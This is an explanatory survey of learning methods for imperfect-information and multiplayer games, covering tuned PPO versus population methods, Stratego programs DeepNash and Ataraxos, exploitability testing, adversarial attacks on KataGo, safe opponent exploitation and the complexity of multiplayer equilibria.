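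Some games do not have this shape. In the Disc game, which consists entirely of cycles, no population size was enough. In Blotto, where players divide their troops among several battlefields, the groups keep growing as play improves, because an unexploitable player has to mix evenly over every way of assigning the same troop counts to different battlefields.

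## Which deep learning methods work best in large games?

Population methods such as AlphaStar's league train many networks to keep a learner from cycling through the same strategies. Training one network against itself takes less computation, and can be done with an ordinary policy gradient method of the kind used for single-agent problems. For about a decade, most researchers assumed that this would fail in games with hidden information, so they built deep versions of fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation instead. In 2025, Rudolph and colleagues challenged that assumption with the largest comparison of such methods so far.

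### What a generic policy gradient method does

The most common method is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The network plays a batch of games and estimates the advantage of each action it took, which is how much better the action did than the policy's average from the same position. Training raises the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowers the others. A clipping rule limits each change. With a clip of 0.1, if the policy played an action 30% of the time, raising its probability past 33% does not improve the training objective any further. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions.

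These parts do the same jobs as the three terms of magnetic mirror descent, which increase payoff, pull the policy towards a random reference and keep each step small. Because magnetic mirror descent had already done well in hidden-information games, Rudolph and colleagues hypothesised that well-tuned generic methods would match or beat deep methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimisation. They suspected that PPO had looked weak in earlier papers because nobody had tuned it for these games. Researchers expected it to fail, and the usual settings came from single-agent problems, which need much less randomness.

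### Five games with exact exploitability

To test the hypothesis, Rudolph and colleagues needed games large enough to be a fair test of deep learning but small enough to compute an exact best response. Most earlier papers measured exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information sets, or reported only head-to-head results, which can be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. They wrote fast code for five larger games with payoffs between −1 and 1.

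| Game | Information sets | Game states | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 236 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 19.1 billion | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 19.9 billion | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion | 0.550 |

In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns raising a claim about all four dice until one calls the other a liar. The other games are tic-tac-toe and Hex, played on 3 × 3 boards where players cannot see each other's pieces. In Hex, each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board. A player who tries an occupied cell has to choose again or, in the "abrupt" versions, loses the turn.

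The code represents the network's policy in sequence form, which is about 1,000 times more compact than the game tree, and computes both players' best responses in 30 to 90 seconds. OpenSpiel ran out of memory on these games with 256 GB available.

### Seven algorithms and 7,000 runs

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms, drawing 50 random settings for each. The settings changed most default values by up to a factor of eight in either direction. They ran every setting three times on every game, for 5,250 runs. They then reran the five best settings for each algorithm and game ten times with new random seeds, which added 1,750 runs. The reruns matter because the settings that score best out of 50 do so partly by luck. Each run lasted 10 million game steps, and all the algorithms used networks of the same size.

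| Algorithm | Based on | Exploitability in the five games |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, its variant PPG, magnetic mirror descent | Policy gradients | Lowest overall, and roughly equal to one another |
| Regularised Nash Dynamics | Policy gradients with a moving reference | Close in a few cases, usually worse |
| Neural fictitious self-play | Fictitious play | Close in a few cases, usually worse |
| Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) | Double oracle | Poor, apart from some runs in Dark Hex |
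| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation | Far behind in every game |

Head-to-head matches gave a similar ranking. Some PSRO runs found an exact equilibrium in Dark Hex, the only one of the five games where the first player can always win without randomising. In the other four, PSRO has to build a mixture from many separately trained policies. In the four board games, PSRO's median exploitability across its 50 settings was between 0.99 and the maximum of 1. Training each new policy for longer made the results worse, probably because it left time for fewer policies.

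The size of the entropy bonus mattered a great deal. The best coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular libraries are between 0 and 0.01, so a researcher who ran PPO with its default settings would have concluded that it doesn't work. For example, a uniformly random choice among nine moves has an entropy of ln 9, or about 2.2, so the bonus is 0.22 with a coefficient of 0.1 but only 0.022 with a coefficient of 0.01.

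### How far the result goes

Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established their hypothesis. Four of their five games are closely related, and all five are tiny compared with Stratego or no-limit poker. They tested the original versions of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, which have dozens of successors. Early tests suggested that every algorithm would keep improving beyond 10 million steps, so longer runs might change the ranking.

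The starting points for tuning may have favoured the methods that did best. The default entropy coefficient came from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent in similar games, while the defaults for neural fictitious self-play came from Leduc hold'em. Samuel Sokota, who co-invented magnetic mirror descent, co-wrote the study, but so did Gabriele Farina, who helped develop ESCHER, the method that did worst.

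Deep learning was also less accurate than a tabular method in these games. After 10 million steps, magnetic mirror descent had an exploitability of about 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex, estimated with a trained opponent. Discounted CFR, which stores a table, reached about 0.001 after 512 iterations. Neural networks become necessary when the table no longer fits in memory, but nobody can compute exploitability exactly in games that large.

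Several later papers bear on the ranking:

- *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) used a small auction game with about 6,655 states. PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007 and PPO 0.031, though PPO's result varied a lot between runs. Neural fictitious self-play did not converge with the same budget. The scores are for averages of each method's late policies, not its last one.
- Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, asked why Regularised Nash Dynamics had lagged behind PPO. They suspected its update rule, which researchers have refined much less than PPO's, and so combined the moving reference with PPO-style updates. The result was as exploitable as earlier methods or less so on Leduc hold'em and two of the larger games.
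- Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tuned PPO and similar methods further on three of the five games and got lower exploitability than Rudolph and colleagues had. They compared only policy gradient methods, and Farina worked on both papers, so this is not an independent check of the ranking.

Xu and colleagues tested their newer neural versions of counterfactual regret minimisation against five other methods, but not against PPO or magnetic mirror descent. Rudolph and colleagues tested only one neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation, ESCHER. Neither study therefore compares the strongest neural regret-minimisation methods with the strongest policy-gradient methods.

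Fan and Farina also found a weakness in PPO that is specific to games like these. Suppose a player in matching pennies chooses heads and the opponent, who cannot see this, then picks a side at random. The player gets 1 or −1, so the result makes heads look very good or very bad, although its true advantage is zero. In a single-agent problem this noise fades as the policy settles on one action, but it persists at a mixed equilibrium. Their method, VRPO, trains a second network that sees both players' hidden information and estimates the value of every action. VRPO then averages over what the players might have done next instead of using only what they did. It was at least 15% less exploitable than the other methods in all three games, for about 5% more computation. In no-limit hold'em, it beat Slumbot without any search by 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands.

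In larger games, researchers estimate exploitability by training an opponent against the policy. This gives only a lower bound, so a weak policy can appear hard to exploit. *NashDreamer* (2026) trained ten PPO opponents against each policy in Goofspiel, a bidding game with 13 cards. For two of the ten policies that one method produced, these opponents did worse on average than a copy of the policy would have.

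### DeepNash

Stratego is a much larger test. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. The ranks stay hidden until two pieces fight. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Programs like DeepStack estimate a value for every hand a player could hold, but doing this for every Stratego arrangement is impossible.

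DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) avoided the problem by not using search. Perolat and colleagues trained one network by self-play with Regularised Nash Dynamics, over 7.21 million updates on 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games. They changed the reference policy every 10,000 updates early on and every 100,000 later. A network of this kind gives every legal move some probability, so it occasionally blunders. If a player blunders in 0.1% of moves, the chance of at least one blunder in 300 moves is 26%, and an opponent can wait for one. Further training near the end therefore removed moves with a probability below 3% and rounded the remaining probabilities to multiples of 1/32.

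In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games of Stratego on the website Gravon and ranked third on the site. It won at least 97% of its games against eight older programs. That December, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* that the game "has now been mastered".

This was premature. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that most strong players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and the losses included games against most of the top-ranked players who tried it.

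### Ataraxos

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Sokota and colleagues describe Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human Stratego players. It learned from scratch by self-play, using one network to arrange the pieces and another to choose moves and predict the result.

Training began with large updates and a strong penalty for predictable play, and both shrank as it went on. If the penalty fell too slowly, the program stayed weak. If it fell too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. Training also skipped moves that made little difference to the result, which made each round about 2.5 times faster and, to the researchers' surprise, made the final program stronger.

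For search during play, Ataraxos has a third network, the belief network, which estimates the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces. In self-play the true ranks are known, so every position is a training example. Before each move, the program:

1. samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network;
2. tries each candidate move in those arrangements, lets the move network play both sides for up to 40 moves, and averages the predicted results;
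3. applies one magnetic mirror descent update to its policy for the current position, and draws its move from the result.

A search of 1,000 such playouts takes about 1.3 seconds per move and makes the program about 120 Elo points stronger than the move network alone, a gap that normally means winning two games out of three. The gain was about 50 points when the belief network ignored the opponent's behaviour. The updated policy in step 3 must stay close to the original. Without that limit, the program was about 360 points weaker than the move network alone, because the search exploited quirks of its own simulated opponent that other players don't share.

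Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks in 2025. He earned $100 for each win and knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could repeat any trick that worked. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* has recordings of all 20. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at that year's world championship. In Barrage Stratego, a variant with 8 pieces per player, the network without search beat Niemeijer 26 to 21 with 3 draws, and the version with search beat him 31 to 14 with 5 draws.

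Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, using 16 graphics processors for a week and 4 more for four days to train the belief network. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices, based on a DeepNash author's recollection that it took two to three months. Ataraxos needed about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash, so faster hardware does not explain the whole difference in cost.

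DeepNash and Ataraxos have never played each other. When Sokota's team proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. The two programs can only be compared by their results against people such as Niemeijer, who beat DeepNash in 2023 and lost heavily to Ataraxos.

### Generals.io

Straka, Lisý and Schmid left out even more in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In Generals.io, an online strategy game, two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. They move at the same time, twice a second, and see only the area around their own territory.

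The agent is a network with 15 million weights, trained by PPO for seven days on four GPUs. It played only against its current self, and its only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It used no human games or search. The entropy coefficient started at 0.05 and fell to about 0.006 after 30,000 rounds of training. The only simplification was to start the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and move them further apart as the agent improved, because a beginner almost never finds a base 17 or more steps away.

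The agent then spent two months on the public ladder for two-player games. It was first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189 to 67 and 32 to 18, and the two strongest earlier programs 13 to 0 and 22 to 1. One of those programs, by Straka and Schmid, had used human games, a population of opponents and extra rewards for intermediate goals.

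Straka and colleagues then changed parts of the recipe to see what mattered:

- **Averaging the weights.** A running average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 rounds beat the latest network by 65 Elo points on average, and still by 32 at the end. Averaging the weights nearly averages the behaviour here, because successive versions of the network are very similar.
- **Skipping unimportant moves.** Training on only the quarter of moves with the largest advantages halved the time per round. It did not clearly improve learning per game, unlike in Stratego.
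- **Extra rewards.** Rewards for intermediate goals put the agent 150 points ahead after a day of training on one processor, but only 90 ahead after two days.
- **Schedules.** Three different ways of lowering the entropy coefficient and the step size worked about equally well. Each was a single run, and all three lowered both quantities.

In a fighting game with hidden information, *FootsiesGym* (2026) found that PPO did about as well without an entropy schedule as with one, so the schedule may matter less in some games.

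### Why this does not contradict the results on cycling

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Generals.io agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent in training | Itself | Itself | Itself |
| Control of predictable play | Penalty of fixed strength, moving reference | Penalty that weakens over time | Entropy bonus that weakens over time |
| Search during play | No | Yes | No |
| Training hardware | 1,024 nodes of Google's AI chips, 2–3 months | 16 graphics processors for a week, 4 for four days | 4 graphics processors for a week |

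All three systems use self-play, but none uses a learning rule covered by the theorems on cycling. Those theorems apply to rules that update only to increase payoff. A penalty for predictable play can outweigh the drift away from equilibrium if the update steps are small enough.

In the game *xy*, one player chooses *x* to minimize the product and the other chooses *y* to maximize it. Suppose each player also has a penalty of α/2 times the square of its own number. With step size η, each simultaneous gradient step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − ηα)² + η², so the players converge only if η is less than 2α/(1 + α²).

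| Penalty α | Step size η | Change in squared distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | +1% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | +0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −1% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01% |

With a weak penalty and large steps, the players still spiral outwards, which may be why PPO failed with its default settings. The units here differ from PPO's, so the numbers are only an analogy. Lowering the penalty alone restarts the spiral, but lowering the step size with it, as Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent did, keeps the players moving inwards. The convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent has a similar condition, which Yu and colleagues state as the penalty being larger than the step size times a constant that depends on the game.

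This argument explains why convergence is possible but does not prove it for these systems. The proofs apply to policies stored as tables of probabilities, with exact payoffs, and Fan and Farina note that PPO has no general convergence theorem when a neural network stores the policy. Some cycling may well remain. Straka and colleagues suspect that averaged weights help because they retain strategies for beating opponents that the latest network no longer meets. Another possible explanation is that averaging smooths out noisy updates, and their experiments do not separate the two.

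## Does beating the best humans show that a system is near equilibrium?

Beating the best humans does not show that a system is near equilibrium, although a system near equilibrium should at least roughly break even against them. A match shows only how a system does against particular opponents, and when strategies beat each other in a cycle, the opponent best suited to beating it may do far better. In Littman's grid soccer, the self-play Q-learner usually beat a hand-written policy but lost every game to a challenger trained to beat it. Elo ratings cannot show that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because they give each player a single number.

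### Searching for the worst opponent

No-limit hold'em is too large for researchers to compute an exact best response, so they build an opponent designed to exploit the system's weaknesses. How much it wins gives a lower bound on the system's exploitability.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a simple opponent of this kind, called local best response. It checks how the program under test would act with each of the 1,326 possible hands, and uses this to work out how likely each hand is after every bet. It then values each of its own moves as if nobody would bet again afterwards.

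Suppose the pot holds 4 chips and local best response has no bet to call. If it would win 40% of the time when both players check to the end, checking is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 chips. Suppose a bet of 4 makes the program fold half the time, and local best response beats 30% of the hands that call. Betting is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 4) = 1.8 chips, so it bets.

This method won more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand from each of four leading competition programs. A player who folds every hand loses only 750. Yet in the 2016 competition, no program in the top three beat another by more than 24. Most of the four programs' losses to the method came from card abstraction, the merging of similar hands. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, but it had lost its match against Slumbot.

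The size of the bound depends heavily on the tester. Local best response won only 619 per hand from one program when it could use 56 bet sizes from the start. It tends to bet too much too early, so it won 5,062 when it had to wait until the third betting round. Against another program, it lost 536 when limited to the bet sizes in that program's plan, although a full best response with the same bet sizes would have won 90. Local best response won 2,403 when it used other bet sizes. A tester's loss therefore gives almost no information about how exploitable a program is.

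### Training the opponent

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, replaced the hand-written rules with an opponent trained in the same way as AlphaZero, except that its search used the tested program's own policy to predict replies. In Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice, where exact values are available, the learned opponent found 86% to 97% of the true duality gap.

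In chess, it learned to beat an AlphaZero copy at 50,000 training updates but not at 100,000 or more, probably because it never won a game to learn from. The copy could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, so it was far from unbeatable.

Timbers and colleagues also point out that exploitability is not very informative in a game like chess. A program that loses to only one very clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns, since a best responder beats both every time. The two differ in how much training an opponent needs to find a winning line.

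Researchers now often use this approach in large games. Yu and colleagues train a new PPO opponent against each saved version of a policy and also play the policies against one another. Ding recommends using the same learning algorithm and settings to test every method, for a fair comparison.

### Adversarial policies in Go

The most thorough search for an exploit in a superhuman program targeted KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. KataGo learns by self-play with search, as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents, called adversaries, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could query its network on any position but had no access to its weights.

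The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by tricking KataGo into passing when the adversary was ahead under computer scoring rules. A hand-coded rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against the patched program, using 14% of KataGo's training computation.

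The second adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until just before the capture. KataGo is much stronger than any human when its search makes 4,096 visits to positions per move, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the adversary averaged about 0.95 per game. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

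The adversary is a poor Go player, so there is a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. People can also use the adversary's strategy. One of the researchers, an expert player, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the trick was under way. The adversary soon won almost no games. After more training, the adversary was winning again, taking 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

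In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how new attackers did against each defended program.

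| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker, ring attack | 512 | 81% |
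| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. The new attacker in the fifth row took less than 5% as much computation to train as the defender, but won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

Each defended program did well against the attacks it had trained on, but none learned a general rule about rings. Small changes to the stones inside the ring, which a person would hardly notice, were enough to beat them again. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since an agent that only meets opponents like itself may never see such positions.

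The newest network in these tests is from May 2024, so the tests do not show how current versions would perform. In August 2026, former world champion Ke Jie said in a live stream that people can now beat the strongest programs by deliberately playing chaotic, bad-looking moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His claim fits the earlier findings, but it is not a measured result.

A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin won the deciding game with solid, peaceful play rather than a trick. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and Shin had five hours. The head start was worth about 18.5 points and gave Shin a 99% starting chance of winning, so the match gives no lower bound on KataGo's exploitability in even games.

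### Does it matter if the attackers are weak players?

One reply to these results is that the attackers are bad at Go and win only from positions that almost never occur in normal games. This is a good defence of the claim that KataGo plays ordinary Go better than any human. If KataGo faces only people who play normally, its average results matter more than its worst case.

The attackers' losses to amateurs do not support the claim that KataGo is near equilibrium. Exploitability depends on how a player does against its worst-case opponent, and that opponent's results against others are irrelevant. The positions the attackers exploit are rare only because neither side steers towards them in normal play, and an opponent who knows about them can do so. An equilibrium player would beat the same attackers easily, as amateurs already do.

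It is unclear whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could remove, or whether a new exploit will turn up however many are fixed. A comment in the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* raises both possibilities. Most of the successful attacks use some form of ring, which suggests there are only a few bugs. But the passing and gift attacks are quite different, and no defence so far has held against a newly trained attacker. Tseng and colleagues found that the attackers took 18 times as much computation to train as the defences in their nine-round experiment, so training against a much larger set of attacks might be enough to make KataGo robust if the attacks took less computation to find.

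Both groups suggest that methods designed to find equilibria, such as PSRO or DeepNash's, might be more robust than plain self-play, but neither tested this. Ataraxos offers some evidence, since its strategy was fixed and a world champion was free to adapt to it. But 20 games against one person are a much weaker search for weaknesses than thousands of GPU-days of training.

### What equilibrium play gives up

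Even an exact equilibrium strategy may not be the best way to play against a particular opponent. It earns more than the value of the game only when the opponent makes a move that is a mistake against that strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, no move is a mistake against it, so it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while paper would win every time.

Poker allows many such mistakes, but equilibrium play does not fully exploit them. Timbers and colleagues played a nearly exact equilibrium strategy against a weak learned agent that was more exploitable than random play. In Leduc hold'em, the equilibrium strategy won only about 30% of what a best responder would have won, and in Liar's Dice it won 87%.

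A similar choice came up for Obscuro, a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a position where a risky tactic wins at once at least half the time and otherwise leaves Obscuro three points of material down. The tactic is probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but a quiet endgame would be a safer way to beat a weak one. Obscuro's designers deliberately chose equilibrium play, as most builders of such programs have.

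### Exploiting an opponent safely

A program can instead build a model of its opponent and play a best response to that model, but it may lose badly if the model is wrong or the opponent changes. A restricted Nash response, which Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a compromise. It is an equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play freely. The player does not know whether the opponent is following the model or playing freely.

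If the model says that the opponent always plays rock, the result in rock-paper-scissors is:

| Probability *p* | Player's strategy | Average win against always-rock | Worst-case average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 1/3 each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

No strategy with a worst-case loss of at most 1/3 wins more than 2/3 against always-rock. More generally, *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that a restricted Nash response is the best response to the model of the opponent among all strategies with some limit on their worst-case loss.

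The designer still has to choose *p*. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) proposes a version in which the program builds a model from the opponent's past actions and sets the strength of its response according to its confidence in that model.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed that a player can exploit opponents in a repeated game and still average at least the value of the game against anyone. The player tracks how much it can safely risk. This amount starts at zero and grows by what the player gains on average from the opponent's mistakes, so lucky wins do not increase it.

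In three-card poker, a first player who always bets when holding the 2 loses an extra 1/18 of a chip per hand, on average, to the second player's equilibrium strategy. After 18 such hands, the second player can risk one chip trying to exploit the first and still expect at least the value of the game overall. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy wins nothing extra from someone who always plays rock, so there is no safe way to exploit them.

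The method needs the equilibrium strategy and the value of the game, which nobody has for no-limit hold'em. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) therefore uses the worst-case payoff of an approximate strategy as the floor. This gives a weaker guarantee that depends on the quality of the approximation.

Programs can also learn to exploit weak opponents directly. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained a poker agent that won more than a baseline did against every weak opponent in its tests on three-card poker and Leduc hold'em. In Leduc, the agent came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy. This does not show that the agent is safe from exploitation, since always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors also breaks even against the equilibrium strategy.

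### Choosing among equilibria

Equilibria of the same game can earn different amounts against imperfect opponents. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) showed that the equilibrium found depends on the algorithm. When its starting reference is an even mixture, Regularised Nash Dynamics tends to find the most random equilibrium. In tests on 180 random matrix games, both it and CFR+ converged in 162. Regularised Nash Dynamics found the most random equilibrium in all 162, while CFR+ found a less random one in 94% of them. With a different starting reference, Regularised Nash Dynamics found a different equilibrium.

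In three-card poker, Regularised Nash Dynamics produced a strategy that bluffs 18% of the time when holding a 1, and CFR+ produced one that bluffs 7% of the time. Both are equilibrium strategies for the first player. Leal tested them against opponents who fold or call too often, and the strategy that bluffs more did better at all 25 levels of error.

Kuhn's formulas suggest why equilibrium strategies can earn different amounts against the same weak opponent. An equilibrium first player who bluffs more also bets more often with a 3. If the second player changes how often they call with a 2 or bluff with a 1, the first player earns the same with every equilibrium strategy. But if the second player sometimes folds a 3 or calls with a 1, the first player earns more with an equilibrium strategy that bets more often.

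The difference was at most 0.018 chips per hand, or about a third of the value of the game. On two matrix games, the less random CFR+ strategy did better against 17 of 25 opponents, so the most random equilibrium is not always the best choice. Leal tested only one game with hidden information, and only with exact tables, so it is an open question whether the same holds for neural networks in large games.

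## What changes with more than two players?

When rewards sum to zero, two players are pure opponents, but three or more need not be, because one player's loss can go to any of the others and two players can gain together at the expense of a third.

### Adding a passive player

Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) that any game can be made zero-sum by adding a player who makes no choices and receives whatever brings the total to zero. In Nash's two-player game from the first section, both players receive 1 if their choices match and lose 10 otherwise, so the added player would receive −2 after a match and 20 after a mismatch. The original two players face the same decisions as before and still have no way to know which equilibrium the other is aiming for.

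Any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. A method that solves every three-player zero-sum game would therefore solve every two-player game. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2005), in *Three-Player Games Are Hard*, proved that finding an equilibrium of a general three-player game is PPAD-complete. Chen and Deng, in *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium*, proved the same for two players, so the result also holds for three-player zero-sum games.

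PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though the proof that one exists gives little help in finding it. If a finite network of arrows between points has at most one arrow into each point and one out of it, the network consists only of separate paths and loops, so a path that starts at a known point must end at another. A short program can look up the arrows at any point, but if the points have 100-digit binary names, there are about 10^30 of them, and following the path to its end may take nearly that many steps. PPAD consists of the problems that we can translate into finding such an end.

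A problem in PPAD is complete if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, but most researchers doubt that there is one.

According to *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025), the hardness extends to approximate equilibria whose error ε shrinks only polynomially as the game grows. This means that no efficient learning rule for three-player zero-sum games can match the guarantee that multiplicative weights has with two players, unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. If such a rule existed, a computer could run it for all three players to find an approximate equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report that, with more than two players, the best algorithms guaranteed to find an equilibrium can handle only a handful of strategies per player.

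### Equilibrium strategies that guarantee nothing

In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues describe a game in which strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. Players A, B and C each choose heads or tails once and use that choice against both opponents. A wins 1 from B if their choices match and loses 1 to B otherwise. The same rule applies to B against C and to C against A.

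| A, B, C choose | Payoffs to A, B, C | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads, heads | 0, 0, 0 | Yes |
| Tails, tails, tails | 0, 0, 0 | Yes |
| Tails, heads, heads | 0, 2, −2 | No, C would get 2 by switching to tails |

If A aims for the all-tails equilibrium while B and C aim for all heads, C loses 2, the worst result in the game. C could have guaranteed an average of 0 by tossing a coin, since each opponent would then match C half the time. Equilibrium strategies therefore lack the guarantee and interchangeability they have in two-player zero-sum games.

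The safest strategy may not belong to any equilibrium either. Suppose we remove the game between C and A and make A always choose heads. In one equilibrium, B chooses tails and C chooses heads, which gives A −1, B 0 and C 1. In another, B tosses a coin and C chooses heads, and all three average 0, so A and C have no single value. C's safest strategy is again to toss a coin. But then B's choice affects only its average payoff against A, so B chooses tails, and C would do better by always choosing heads.

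### What regret minimisation still delivers

Regret guarantees apply to each player separately, so they hold with any number of players and any rewards. If every player's average regret shrinks to zero, the distribution of their joint actions over past rounds approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, one per player, from which no player can gain on average by always playing one fixed action while the others follow the distribution. Play approaches this equilibrium because, if everyone repeats their actions from a randomly drawn past round, the most a player can gain on average by switching to a fixed action is that player's average regret.

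Unlike a Nash equilibrium, this distribution can link the players' choices. Suppose that in Nash's game, matching on the second option gives each player 2 instead of 1, and a referee tosses a coin to tell both players which option to take. Each player averages 1.5 if both follow the referee. A player who always chose the first option while the other followed the referee would average −4.5, and one who always chose the second would average −4, so following the referee is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If each player tosses a separate coin instead, they mismatch half the time and average −4.25. Either player could then gain 0.25 by always choosing the second option, so tossing separate coins is not a Nash equilibrium.

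This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (Kalogiannis and Panageas, 2023) proves that if neither player can gain more than ε by deviating from a coarse correlated equilibrium, then neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating when both independently play their marginal strategies from it. The proof covers Markov games as well as matrix games.

### Sums of pairwise games

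Equilibria are also easy to compute in zero-sum games where the players interact only in pairs. In a polymatrix game, each player chooses one action, uses it in a separate two-player game against each neighbour in a network, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The game among A, B and C is an example. Cai and colleagues show that a linear program finds an equilibrium if the payoffs of all players always sum to zero.

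The program chooses a mixture and a number *w* for each player, where *w* must be at least the player's payoff from any single action against the others' mixtures. It minimises the sum of the *w*s. Because the players' actual payoffs sum to zero, the smallest possible sum for given mixtures equals the total of what each player could gain by deviating alone. This total is a many-player version of the duality gap. Its minimum is zero, which it reaches exactly when the mixtures form an equilibrium.

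Pairwise payoffs keep the program linear because each term contains the probabilities of only one opponent. They also keep it small. With 50 players and 10 actions each, the program has 550 variables, while a full payoff table would need to cover 10^50 combinations of actions.

Individual pairs of players do not have to be zero-sum. In an example by Cai and colleagues, several evaders each choose an exit, and each inspector checks one exit in their own area. An inspector wins 1 for each evader caught, and an evader who gets away wins 1. The total always equals the number of evaders, so subtracting that constant from one player's payoff makes the game zero-sum. Cai and Daskalakis prove in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games* that any game of this type has an equivalent version in which every pair's payoffs sum to a constant.

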